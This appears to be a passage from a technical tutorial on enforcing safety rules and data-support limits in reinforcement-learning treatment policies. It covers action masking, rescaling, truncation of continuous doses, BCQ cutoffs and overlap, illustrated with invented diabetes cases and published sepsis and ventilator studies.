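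*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a survey of methods that guarantee safety at every step, gives the same formula. π_𝒜 is the original policy conditioned on the treatment being allowed. Drawing treatments from the original policy until an allowed one comes up gives the same probabilities and takes 1/Z draws on average.

In case one, the allowed treatments are no change (A, probability 0.03), the DPP-4 inhibitor (D, 0.01) and basal insulin (E, 0). Their probabilities sum to Z = 0.04, so the masked policy assigns probability 0.75 to A, 0.25 to D and 0 to E. In case two, only insulin is allowed, so Z is 0 and the formula divides by zero. A later section covers this problem.

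### The closest policy that obeys the ban

Rescaling is not the only way to redistribute the 0.96 that the mask removes. One could share it equally among the three allowed treatments, for instance, which would give A 0.35, D 0.33 and E 0.32. The case for rescaling is that it changes the policy as little as possible, if one measures change by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

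This is zero when q and π are the same distribution and positive otherwise. Now let q be any distribution that gives barred treatments no probability. For every allowed treatment, π(a|s) equals Z times π_𝒜(a|s), and substituting this gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}(s)} q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{Z\,\pi_{\mathcal{A}}(a|s)}=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathcal{A}})-\log Z$$

Z does not depend on q, so the left side is smallest when KL(q‖π_𝒜) is zero, which happens only when q = π_𝒜. The remaining distance is −log Z. In case one it is −ln 0.04, or 3.22 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). A policy that always left the prescription unchanged would be 3.51 nats away, and one that always added the DPP-4 inhibitor would be 4.61 nats away. Equal sharing is infinitely far away because it gives insulin a nonzero probability where the original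 policy gives it zero.

The order of the arguments matters. If π gives any barred treatment a positive probability, KL(π‖q) is infinite for every q that obeys the ban, so it can't be used to rank the candidates.

The result doesn't show that π_𝒜 leads to good outcomes for patients, because the derivation considers only closeness to the original policy and uses no Q-values. π_𝒜 is also the closest policy only within each state, not necessarily over a sequence of visits. Suppose that at a first visit the policy gives treatments X and Y with probability 0.5 each, and that both are allowed. After X, the allowed treatments at the second visit have a total probability of 0.04 under the original policy, while after Y every treatment is allowed. Rescaling doesn't change the first visit, so the expected distance over both visits is 0.5 × 3.22, or 1.61 nats. A policy that chose X only 4% of the time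 would have a total distance of 0.65 nats. Masking a Q-function only at execution has a similar fault.

### What a small allowed mass does to the choice

Z is the probability that a treatment drawn from the unmasked policy is allowed. When Z is close to 1, the unmasked policy rarely selects a barred treatment, and rescaling barely changes the probabilities of the allowed ones. When Z is 0.04, the unmasked policy selects a barred treatment 96% of the time, and rescaling multiplies every remaining probability, and any error in it, by 25.

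A second training run, on the same data with a different random seed, might produce a policy with A at 0.01 and D at 0.03. Without a mask, the two policies would be almost impossible to tell apart, since they differ in only 2% of decisions for this patient. With the mask, one recommends the DPP-4 inhibitor 25% of the time and the other 75%, so rescaling has enlarged the difference from 2 percentage points to 50.

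There is little reason to trust that difference here. Clinicians chose no change 20 times as often as the DPP-4 inhibitor for similar patients. The learned policy reduces that ratio to 3 to 1, which is an improvement if the Q-values are correct. But the masked policy still recommends no change three times out of four, even though the patient's blood sugar is above target and no change has the lowest Q-value of the five treatments. Masking lowers the policy's average Q-value from 0.67 to 0.44, while always adding the DPP-4 inhibitor would give 0.55.

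Masking the Q-function instead picks insulin, which has no records. The rescaled policy avoids insulin only because its probability was already zero. Neither method usually picks the DPP-4 inhibitor, though a doctor might well prefer it because it has a higher Q-value than no change and at least a few records.

### Masking the scores inside a network

A policy network usually produces a score for each treatment, called a logit and written l(a), and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

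$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{e^{l(a)}}{\sum_b e^{l(b)}}$$

To mask a treatment, programmers replace its logit with minus infinity, or with a large negative number such as −100,000,000, before applying softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so a barred treatment gets zero probability and adds nothing to the softmax denominator. The result is the rescaled policy. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three actions have equal logits and so a probability of one third each. Barring one raises the probability of each of the other two to one half.

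*Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) describes an equivalent operation, adding the logarithm of the mask to the logits. This logarithm is 0 for an available action and minus infinity for an eliminated one. But a second formula in the paper gives available actions their original probabilities without dividing by Z, which is correct only if Z is 1. In case one, the probabilities would add up to 0.04.

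Masking the logits also affects how the network learns. Policy-gradient algorithms sample a treatment, observe the total reward G that follows, and adjust the network's parameters θ in the direction G∇log π(a|s). The policy gradient theorem shows that this raises the expected reward on average. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved that the theorem still applies with a mask, provided that the update uses the masked probabilities. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit alone or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked policy is a differentiable function of θ, as the theorem requires.

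They illustrate this with four actions that have equal logits and always earn a reward of 1. Without a mask, sampling the first action gives the four logits a gradient of (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). With the third action barred, the gradient is (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33), so the barred action's logit is not updated.

One can write the difference in terms of the allowed mass:

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\mathcal{A}}(a|s)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a|s)-\nabla_\theta\log Z(s)$$

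An easy programming mistake is to sample from the masked policy but leave out the last term when updating. Huang and Ontañón call this naive masking. Suppose that in case one every treatment always earned 1. The correct update would then be zero on average. With a step size of 1, the naive update would on average raise the logits of A and D by 0.72 and 0.24, and lower those of B and C by 0.60 and 0.36. The policy would drift towards no change only because the masked policy already chose it more often.

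Most algorithms subtract an estimate of the average reward from G. If that estimate were exact, the missing term would cancel, because log Z is the same whichever treatment the agent samples, but in practice the estimate is noisy. Huang and Ontañón used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which also makes several passes over each batch of data using ratios of new to old probabilities. Including the mask changes these ratios.

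They trained agents to harvest resources in μRTS, a simple real-time strategy game, with four random seeds per setting. A randomly chosen unit is valid 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and 0.34% of the time on the largest. The table gives the average reward per game. The penalty row shows the best of four penalty sizes on each map.

| Method | 4×4 map | 10×10 | 16×16 | 24×24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
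| Masking | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Naive masking | 59.6 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| Penalty for invalid actions | 40.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Masking in training, no mask afterwards | 33.5 | 25.9 | 17.3 | 17.4 |

Penalties worked only on the smallest map, because on the larger maps the agents hardly ever found a valid action that earned anything. Naive masking did surprisingly well on reward, perhaps because of the partial cancellation just described. But its policy changed far more between updates, and on the largest map it took 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for correct masking.

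### Masking during training and masking a finished policy

The last row of the table shows that a policy trained under a safety rule does not necessarily learn it. On the largest map, agents without their mask gave about 150 commands per game to invalid units, in games of at most 200 steps. Barred logits receive no gradient, so training never pushes them down. Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026) raise the same objection for factory scheduling in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*. They compare overriding the probabilities of invalid actions with a method that also adds negative gradients for them, so that the network learns part of the rule. *CAMEL* (2025), in which a language model suggests the range of sensible actions, switches the mask on and off at random during training so that the agent learns to act without it. Neither method makes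 it safe to remove a mask that enforces a hard rule.

Training under the mask has the different benefit of teaching the policy to choose among the allowed treatments. For a softmax policy, the exact gradient for the logit of treatment a is π(a|s) times the amount by which the treatment's Q-value exceeds the policy's average Q-value. For case one, the Q-values in the table give the following figures.

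| | Average Q-value | Gradient for A (no change) | Gradient for D (DPP-4 inhibitor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training without the mask | 0.67 | −0.008 | −0.001 |
| Training with the mask | 0.44 | −0.028 | +0.028 |

Without the mask, both treatments are worse than the average, because metformin and the SGLT2 inhibitor raise it, so training lowers both logits. The gap between them still moves in favour of the DPP-4 inhibitor, but about eight times more slowly than with the mask. Getting the ratio right would also gain little, since swapping the two probabilities would change the unmasked policy's average Q-value by only 0.003. An algorithm that learns from sampled treatments would also draw the DPP-4 inhibitor only once in a hundred tries. The ratio of A to D in a finished policy, which rescaling uses, may therefore depend more on the clinicians' habits, the network's starting values and chance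 than on any comparison of the two treatments.

Masked training is only as good as the Q-values that guide it. The Bellman equation should average over the masked policy's next treatments, just as Q-learning should restrict its maximum to the allowed set. (A recent non-medical example that masks both the choice and the maximum is *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026).)

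In *Dynamic interval restrictions on action spaces in deep reinforcement learning*, Grams (2023) trained simulated agents to cross an empty map, and only after training added obstacles that blocked some directions. He compared several methods, including projection and replacement of forbidden moves, and concludes that only masking the Q-values of a discrete set of moves was effective. When the obstacles were already present in training, the best method depended on the task. A likely explanation for the success of masking is that a Q-function keeps a separate estimate for every move, whereas a policy only has to be right about the one it usually makes. This seems to favour the Q-function for rules that change after training. But Grams's agents could try unusual moves during training and so learn their values, which an offline program can't do.

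A mask that is too strict during training can also make the learned policy worse. Stappert and colleagues used masks to impose managers' rules of thumb on three business problems. The masks produced much better policies for scheduling a car paint shop and were necessary to learn an effective policy for managing peak electricity load. But overly restrictive masks led to worse results because the policy could not explore actions better than those the rules suggested. A clinic faces a similar trade-off when deciding whether a cautious guideline should be a ban or only a default.

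### Softmax over Q-values

The two methods of enforcing a ban meet if one builds the stochastic policy from the Q-function itself. A softmax over Q-values gives treatment a the probability

$$\pi_\tau(a|s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}}$$

where the temperature τ controls how evenly the policy spreads its probability. Every treatment with a finite Q-value gets some probability, so Z is always positive if the allowed set is not empty (at least before rounding). Masking restricts the sum in the denominator to allowed treatments.

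Let a* be an allowed treatment with the highest Q-value. Under the masked policy, the probability of any other allowed treatment a is exp((Q(s,a) − Q(s,a*))/τ) times that of a*. As τ approaches zero, this factor goes to zero for every treatment with a lower Q-value than a*. The masked softmax therefore approaches the masked greedy choice or, if several allowed treatments tie for the highest Q-value, an equal split among them.

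| Temperature τ | Z | A | D | E | −τ log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.576 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.125 |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.106 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.100 |

At the lowest temperature, Z is nearly a thousand times smaller than the learned policy's 0.04, but rescaling does no damage because the ratios among the allowed treatments come directly from their Q-values, however rarely the unmasked policy would choose them. A small Z is a reason for suspicion when training shaped the probabilities individually, but it means much less for a softmax over Q-values, where the temperature largely determines Z. A warning for low Z therefore needs a different threshold for each kind of policy.

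In the last column, the distance −log Z multiplied by the temperature tends, as the temperature approaches zero, to the highest Q-value of any treatment minus the highest Q-value of any allowed treatment. Here that difference is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10, which equals the loss from masking the greedy policy at this visit, as calculated in the previous section.

The softmax also reintroduces insulin, with a probability based on its unsupported Q-value. Multiplying each term by the clinicians' probability of giving the treatment, as some offline methods do, removes insulin again. With that weighting and a temperature of 0.1, the masked policy selects no change with probability 0.82 and the DPP-4 inhibitor with probability 0.18. At a temperature of 0.01, it almost always selects the DPP-4 inhibitor. The same mask and Q-values can therefore lead to any of the three allowed treatments, depending on how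 the designer turned the values into probabilities.

### Doses on a continuous scale

Many treatment decisions involve choosing a dose from a continuous range, so there is no list of options to mask. Suppose insulin doses can range from 0 to 40 units, and a hypothetical rule limits one patient to 10. The policy samples a dose from a normal distribution with a mean of 14 units and a standard deviation of 4.

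The simplest remedy is clipping, which replaces any dose above the limit with the limit. Projection moves a proposed dose to the nearest allowed one. The two methods are the same for a single drug with an upper and a lower limit, but they differ when a rule links several drugs. If two drugs may not exceed 10 units combined and the policy proposes 8 and 6, projection gives 6 and 4. Clipping each drug at 10 would leave both doses unchanged, for a total of 14. The result of projection can also depend on the units used for each drug. Krasowski and colleagues point out that there may be no sensible way to measure distance between unrelated treatments.

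Truncation is the continuous version of rescaling. It removes the part of the distribution outside the allowed range and divides the rest by Z, which is now the area under the curve between the limits (0.16 here). Another option is to map the entire range of doses into the allowed range, so that 0 stays at 0, 40 becomes 10, and the doses in between shrink in proportion.

| Method | Proposal of 14 units | Proposal of 8 units | Average dose | Chance of exactly 10 units |
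|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping or projection | 10 | 8 | 9.7 | 84% |
| Truncation | drawn again | 8 | 7.9 | 0% |
| Linear mapping | 3.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 0% |

Clipping puts most of the probability on the limit. This is desirable if the benefit of insulin rises steadily up to some dose above 10 units and then falls, because the limit is then the best allowed dose. But it leaves no margin for an error in the limit. Also, during training, proposals of 14 and 15 units both become 10 and earn the same reward, so the gradient can be zero. *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2025) describes this as a known weakness of projection.

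Truncation avoids the pile-up because it keeps the relative probabilities of the allowed doses. The difference disappears if the clinic always uses the most likely dose. As Stolz and colleagues note, the peak of a truncated normal distribution is the original mean clipped to the limits, which here is 10 units.

Of these methods, only mapping changes doses that were already allowed. If applied to a finished policy, it would cut a permissible dose of 8 units to 2 for no medical reason. It makes sense only if the policy is trained with the mapping in place, so that the network learns how its outputs will be changed.

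Researchers have compared these methods on robots and control problems, with agents that learned by acting in simulators. In a 2023 survey, Krasowski and colleagues tested projection, linear mapping and replacement, which swaps an unsafe action for a randomly chosen safe one. They used a pendulum and a simulated drone, with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds. All three methods prevented every violation. On the drone task, replacement had the highest average reward, and mapping gave mixed results. Krasowski and colleagues leave advice on offline learning to future research.

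Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, then extended mapping to allowed sets with more complicated shapes. Their "ray mask" pulls each action towards the centre of the allowed set along a straight line. It would turn the 14 units above into about 6.3, so the dose depends on which mapping is used. With their "generator mask", the network chooses a point in a fixed box, and a linear formula converts that point into an allowed action. They compared both masks with truncation and replacement, again over ten seeds.

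| Method | Avoiding an obstacle | Drone in two dimensions | Drone in three dimensions | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint method | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Truncation | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not run |

Masking clearly beat replacement on the obstacle task and the walking robot, but the methods scored almost the same on the two drone tasks. The unconstrained robot scored low partly because the set-up ended an attempt whenever the robot exceeded a power limit. Without that limit, ordinary PPO did slightly better than the ray mask. Truncation is missing from the last column because it ran about 170 times slower than ordinary training.

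The 2024 truncation method also treated Z as a constant when calculating gradients, which amounts to naive masking. The 2025 paper by Stolz and colleagues calculates or approximates Z instead. In two navigation tasks, agents that ignored Z struggled or failed to learn, while agents with a good estimate of it earned high rewards in the simpler task and did much better in the harder one. On a drone, the exact calculation did best with PPO, but one version that ignored Z slightly outperformed the approximations.

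For one drug with a lower and an upper limit, Z is the difference between two values of the cumulative distribution function, and a standard formula draws a truncated dose in a single step, however small Z is. Rules that link several drugs require more computation. The obvious method is to keep drawing combinations until one is allowed, but this can take a very long time when Z is very small. Stolz and colleagues stop after 100 failed draws and switch to a random walk inside the allowed set. The walk is slower per dose but finishes in a predictable time if the set is convex, meaning that any mixture of two allowed combinations is also allowed.

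## Limits set by the data: treatments clinicians have rarely or never used

In case one, masking the Q-function led the policy to choose basal insulin. No kidney rule forbids this treatment, but none of the 200 similar patients received it. Safety rules describe harms that doctors already know about, so a treatment that breaks no rule may still have effects that nobody can estimate.

Masking can make this problem worse. In case one, the rules bar metformin and the SGLT2 inhibitor, the treatments given to 74 of the 200 patients. The remaining options are leaving treatment unchanged, with 120 records, and two drugs with six records between them. The policy therefore has almost no data on the only drugs it can use to intensify treatment.

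### The overlap condition

Off-policy evaluation needs data on whatever the new policy would do. In every state that the new policy π can reach, the behaviour policy π_β must satisfy

$$\pi(a|s)>0\;\Rightarrow\;\pi_\beta(a|s)>0$$

This condition is called overlap. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Rao and colleagues, 2025) lists overlap and the absence of unmeasured confounding as necessary assumptions for importance sampling.

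The masked softmax policy from the previous section shows what goes wrong without overlap. At a temperature of 1, it gives no change a probability of 0.30, the DPP-4 inhibitor 0.34 and insulin 0.36. If the Q-values in the table are the true average outcomes, the policy's value is 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.34 × 0.55 + 0.36 × 0.60, or 0.52. Because the data contain no outcomes for insulin, importance sampling includes only the first two terms and returns 0.31, as if the outcome with insulin were always 0. The average weight is 0.64, so weighted importance sampling returns 0.48, as if insulin did as well as the average of the other two. Neither estimate reveals the problem, though an average weight well below 1 is a useful sign of it. For the masked greedy policy, which always picks insulin, every weight is zero and the weighted estimate is 0/0.

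Methods that fit a Q-function or a patient model produce an estimate for insulin, but only by extrapolating from other treatments or other patients.

A treatment can also satisfy overlap with too few records to estimate its success rate precisely. The DPP-4 inhibitor satisfies it with six. If four of those six patients reached their blood sugar target, an exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 22% to 96%.

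Designers also cannot observe the clinicians' probabilities directly. If none of 200 patients received insulin, the true probability of receiving it could still be as high as 1.5%. A neural network trained to predict clinicians' choices almost never outputs exactly zero, so allowing every treatment with a predicted probability above zero would allow treatments that nobody ever gave. Designers therefore set a cutoff above zero.

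### Relative and absolute cutoffs

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) builds such a cutoff into training. In its original form for a finite list of treatments, it keeps treatment a only if

$$\frac{\pi_\beta(a|s)}{\max_b \pi_\beta(b|s)}>\tau$$

where τ is the cutoff, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. For the invented patient, the clinicians' probabilities are 0.60 for no change (A), 0.25 for metformin (B), 0.12 for the SGLT2 inhibitor (C), 0.03 for the DPP-4 inhibitor (D) and 0 for insulin (E). Dividing by the largest gives 1, 0.42, 0.20, 0.05 and 0. The program drops every treatment at or below the cutoff, then drops those the safety rules bar, and picks the highest Q-value among the rest. During training, the same cutoff restricts the maximum in the Bellman equation.

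| Relative cutoff | Kept by the cutoff | Also allowed in case one | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A | A | A |
| 0.3 | A, B | A | A |
| 0.1 | A, B, C | A | A |
| 0.01 | A, B, C, D | A, D | D |

With a cutoff of 0.3, the policy can therefore only keep the prescription unchanged, even though this patient's blood sugar is above target. The designer has to set the cutoff below 0.05 to allow the DPP-4 inhibitor. At exactly 0.05, the drug's six records are one short of the number needed to pass. Insulin fails at every cutoff, as intended.

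The cutoff excludes rarely used treatments regardless of why they are rare. Clinicians may avoid a drug because it is dangerous for such patients, because it is new or expensive, or out of habit. With a strict cutoff, the policy would reproduce habits such as the Singapore doctors' tendency to leave prescriptions unchanged.

A cutoff on shares also doesn't account for the number of patients used to calculate them. If only three similar patients exist and one received a drug, the drug's relative share is 0.5, so a single record is enough for it to pass a cutoff of 0.3. The section on fallbacks describes a method that counts records instead.

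A relative cutoff always keeps at least one treatment, because the most common one has a ratio of 1, but it can still remove every treatment that the safety rules allow. An absolute cutoff, which applies to π_β(a|s) directly, can remove every treatment. If clinicians choose equally among 25 treatments, each has a probability of 0.04, so an absolute cutoff of 0.05 removes all 25, while a relative cutoff keeps them all. With K treatments, the largest probability is at least 1/K, so an absolute cutoff is certain to keep at least one treatment only if it is at most 1/K (or below 1/K, if treatments that equal the cutoff are removed).

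*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* used 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses and tried eight cutoffs: 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.999. The paper appears to describe absolute cutoffs, in which case only the two lowest would guarantee that at least one treatment remains. But an absolute cutoff of 0.999 would remove every treatment in nearly all states, while a relative one would leave only the most common treatment, so the program may divide by the largest probability first. Anyone reusing a published cutoff needs to know which kind it is, because 0.3 is a mild restriction if relative and a severe one if absolute.

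The result also depends on how the designer estimates the clinicians' probabilities. The sepsis study compared a neural network with a nearest-neighbour method, which finds similar recorded states and calculates the share in which clinicians gave each treatment. The study used 5√n neighbours for n records. Given its patient numbers and four-hour steps, this works out to roughly 2,000 neighbours in the training data. A treatment would therefore pass an absolute cutoff of 0.01 if clinicians gave it in about 20 of those neighbours, even though those 20 may not resemble the patient in the respect that matters for the treatment decision.

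### Support for a whole course of treatment

As the Singapore figures illustrated, a policy can agree with clinicians at most visits and still match very few patients' whole histories.

For this reason the sepsis study also set a minimum effective sample size for finished policies. Patients who survived scored 100 and those who died scored 0. Across the candidate policies, estimated values were close to 100 where the effective sample was small and fell as it grew. The study therefore chose the policy with the highest estimated value only from those that met the minimum. With nearest-neighbour estimates, the minimum was 40 for one-hour steps, 60 for two hours, 145 for four and 275 for eight.

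On the test data, 2 of the 16 selected policies trained with nearest-neighbour estimates fell below their minimum support, as did 9 of the 16 trained with neural-network estimates. One of the neural-network policies scored 96.88, compared with 94.09 for the clinicians, but its score was based on an effective sample of 2.19 patients. According to the study, the minimums were set by hand because there was no standard, and this might bias the results.

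### Keeping only combinations that appear in the data

When a treatment has several settings, most combinations may never occur in the data. *IntelliLung* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained policies for mechanical ventilators on 1,252,505 hours of data from 12,572 intensive-care patients in Europe and the United States. A ventilator policy must choose a control mode, a breathing rate, a tidal volume (the size of each breath), a driving pressure, a pressure to hold between breaths (PEEP) and an oxygen concentration. Clinicians divided the continuous settings into bins, which gave 26,880 combinations. Yousuf and colleagues kept only the 1,870 that occur in the data (about 7%).

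They argue that this removes unsafe combinations of settings, because clinicians avoid those in practice. They give the example of setting both the tidal volume and the oxygen concentration too low, which could deprive the patient of oxygen.

Some of the missing combinations are surely dangerous, but many are probably impossible. The total of 26,880 equals 2 × 7 × 10 × 8 × 6 × 4, which matches the published bins only if tidal volume and driving pressure each have an extra "off" bin. Without those bins, the total would be 21,168. A ventilator uses the tidal volume setting in volume mode and the driving pressure setting in pressure mode. If the unused setting must always be off, only 1,512 combinations are possible in volume mode and 1,176 in pressure mode, or 2,688 in total. The 1,870 observed combinations would then be 70% of what a clinician could select. However, Yousuf and colleagues report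 leaving out this dependence on mode to compare algorithms, so it isn't clear which count applies to their final policies. On either reading, thousands of the excluded combinations could never have occurred, so their absence isn't evidence of clinicians' judgement.

Others may be missing by chance, because they differ by a single bin from something common.

The fact that a treatment appears in the data is also weak evidence that it is safe. One hour of one patient's treatment is enough to put a combination on the list of allowed treatments, even though that hour could be a recording error or a last resort. Yousuf and colleagues acknowledge that their system may still propose unsafe settings if the data contain them.

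A more basic limitation is that the list is the same for every patient. Overlap concerns π_β(a|s), the probability of a treatment for patients like this one, but the list only shows that somebody received it. High pressure with a high oxygen concentration will be on the list because patients with failing lungs need it, and the policy may then select it for a patient whose lungs are nearly healthy. In the diabetes example, the list would allow insulin for the invented patient because some other patients in a large dataset will have started it, even though none of the 200 similar patients did.

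Yousuf and colleagues find the same weakness in how earlier studies compared policies with clinicians. Across all patients, their learned policies choose tidal volumes in roughly the same proportions as clinicians do. To check the match patient by patient, they trained an autoencoder, a network that learns which pairs of patient state and ventilator settings are typical. They then averaged the log-likelihood it gives to each policy's recommendations. This average, which they call "coverage", is higher when the recommendations are closer to the data. For tidal volume, it was −11.77 for one policy and −167.77 for another.

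The restriction is still worth having, because it removes combinations about which the data contain no information at all. It matters especially here because of how the Q-function works. To avoid learning 1,870 separate values, the network learns one value per bin and adds up the six that make a combination. This shares data well, but it implies

$$Q(\text{low},\text{low})=Q(\text{low},\text{normal})+Q(\text{normal},\text{low})-Q(\text{normal},\text{normal})$$

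for any two settings with the others held fixed. If the three values on the right are 8, 8 and 10, the estimate for both settings low is 6, even if the true value is −50. A sum of separate terms can't represent a harm that arises only from the combination, and that is exactly the kind of harm in the paper's own example.

### Turning bins back into doses

A policy that works with bins recommends a range, such as a tidal volume of 6 to 7 ml per kilogram of body weight, and a person or program has to choose a number within it. Suppose nearly all recorded volumes in this bin are 6.0. The learned value of the bin is then the value of giving 6.0. A program that chooses the midpoint gives 6.5, for which there may be hardly any data.

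Yousuf and colleagues measured the size of this effect. They took a policy that outputs exact doses, put its doses into bins, and converted the bins back to doses in four ways.

| Conversion | Coverage |
|---|---|
| None (original doses) | −0.38 |
| Most common recorded value in the bin | −35.99 |
| Random value near the most common one | −262.21 |
| Average recorded value in the bin | −618.84 |
| Random value from anywhere in the bin | −2,452.91 |

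These figures measure how unusual the doses are, not how harmful. Clinicians probably favour round numbers, so the autoencoder may treat an oxygen concentration of 47.3% as extremely unusual, even though its effect on the patient would be much the same as that of 45% or 50%. But the shift also made it impossible to compare the policies' values, because fitted Q-evaluation either diverged or greatly overestimated the policy's value for every conversion except the one that used the most common dose.

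The conversion complicates the paper's main results as well. Fitted Q-evaluation gave the clinicians −8.83, and all three learned policies scored higher.

| Policy | Estimated value | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning, exact doses | −6.90 | −0.38 |
| Conservative Q-learning, bins | −5.42 | −28.53 |
| EDAC, exact doses | −3.02 | −38.13 |

Implicit Q-learning never evaluates unrecorded treatments during training. EDAC trains several Q-functions and lowers the value of treatments on which they disagree. Policies with higher estimated values are further from the data, where fitted Q-evaluation is least reliable and, Yousuf and colleagues warn, can overestimate a policy's value. Converting bins to doses can by itself produce a coverage figure as low as −28.53, so that result doesn't show whether restricting a policy to observed combinations keeps it close to clinicians' practice.

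Bins also cause a problem for safety rules when a limit falls inside one. If a rule caps driving pressure at 15 cmH₂O, a bin that runs from 14 to 18 contains both permitted and forbidden pressures. Allowing the bin risks a pressure of 17, while barring it rules out 14.5. The designer could split the bin at 15, but would need to do so for every limit and, if the limit varies between patients, for every value it can take. It is simpler to convert the bin to a number and then reduce that number if it exceeds the limit. The top bins need particular care. Yousuf and colleagues give PEEP a range of 0 to 20 cmH₂O, but their highest bin for it runs from 20 to 50, with a midpoint of 35.

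Policies that output exact doses avoid the conversion, which is the main reason Yousuf and colleagues recommend them. These policies still need clipping or truncation to limit the dose itself.

### Building the policy from common choices

Matsson and colleagues reverse the usual order of work. They do not train a policy and then restrict it to treatments with support, but start from what clinicians most often do. A decision tree sorts patients into groups and estimates the clinicians' probabilities in each group. The policy keeps the k most common treatments and rescales:

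$$\pi_k(a|s)=\frac{\pi_\beta(a|s)}{Z_k(s)}\quad\text{for the } k \text{ most common treatments, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Here Z_k is the sum of the probabilities kept, so this is the same rescaling as in the previous section, except that it keeps the k most common treatments rather than the allowed ones. With k = 1, the policy always chooses the most common treatment. As k increases, it approaches the clinicians' behaviour. A variant, called outcome-guided below, picks the one of these k treatments that had the best average outcome in the patient's group.

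They tested the method on 1,565 people with rheumatoid arthritis and 11,482 people with sepsis. There were eight treatment options for arthritis and 25 for sepsis. The reward for arthritis was 10 minus the disease activity score at the next visit. For sepsis it was 100 for survival and −100 for death. They split each dataset into training and test patients 50 times and averaged the results. ESS is the effective sample size.

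| Policy | Arthritis: value | Arthritis: ESS | Sepsis: value | Sepsis: ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −1.1 | 779 | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment (k = 1) | 0.7 | 406 | 74.1 | 64 |
| Three most common (k = 3) | −0.5 | 639 | 75.1 | 629 |
| Outcome-guided, k = 3 | 3.2 | 17 | 85.3 | 7 |
| BCQ | −1.8 | 7 | 83.0 | 19 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −0.9 | 6 | 67.3 | 7 |
| Random treatment | 1.7 | 1.3 | 97.9 | 1.6 |

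Ranking the sepsis policies by estimated value alone would put the random policy first. Its score of 97.9 corresponds to 99% survival, compared with 86% under the clinicians, but the estimate rests on an effective sample of fewer than two patients. BCQ is designed to keep policies near the data, but its effective sample is only 7 in one dataset and 19 in the other, so its scores aren't much more reliable.

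The policies built from common choices have far more support in the data, and their estimated gains are much smaller. For sepsis, the increase from 71.6 to 75.1 is less than two percentage points of survival. For arthritis, always making the most common choice appears to lower disease activity by 1.8 points per treatment stage, but confounding could explain some of that. An effective sample size of 406 means that at least half of the roughly 780 test patients received the most common choice at every visit. That choice was often to stay on the same drug, which patients do when it works. The estimate fully adjusts for this only if the recorded state captures how well patients were doing, an assumption that Matsson and colleagues list among their limitations.

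This method still needs safety rules, because each final group in the tree had to contain at least 1% to 5% of the training records, depending on the setting. If patients with an eGFR below 30 make up a smaller share of the records than that, they can't have a group of their own. The most common treatment in the group they share with other patients may then be metformin, which is contraindicated for them.

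The available options depend on whether the designer removes barred treatments before or after ranking treatments by how common they are. For the invented patient, the two most common treatments are "no change" and metformin, so removing metformin after ranking leaves only "no change". If the designer removes barred treatments first, the two most common are "no change" and the DPP-4 inhibitor. The outcome-guided policy would then choose the DPP-4 inhibitor if its average outcome is better, based on six records. This order leaves more options but no longer ensures that they are common. In case two, it would rank insulin first even though there are no records of its use.

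### A penalty for distance from the data

Guarded conservative Q-learning replaces the cutoff with a penalty. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark of simulated patients mentioned earlier, includes a simple version for continuous doses. This version treats each recorded pair of patient state and dose as a point and averages all the points to find their centre. A pair counts as poorly supported if it is more than half as far from the centre as the furthest recorded point. In addition to the usual conservative penalty, the training objective includes a term that lowers the Q-values of poorly supported pairs.

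Distance from the centre is a crude measure of support. If half the patients received no insulin and the other half received 10 units, the centre is 5 units, and the guard would rate that dose as the best supported even though nobody received it. A single extreme record also widens the accepted region for everyone. The original method estimates how densely the data cover each region, and Wang and colleagues describe the distance as a simple substitute for that estimate. Because the guard is a penalty, a high enough Q-value can outweigh it.

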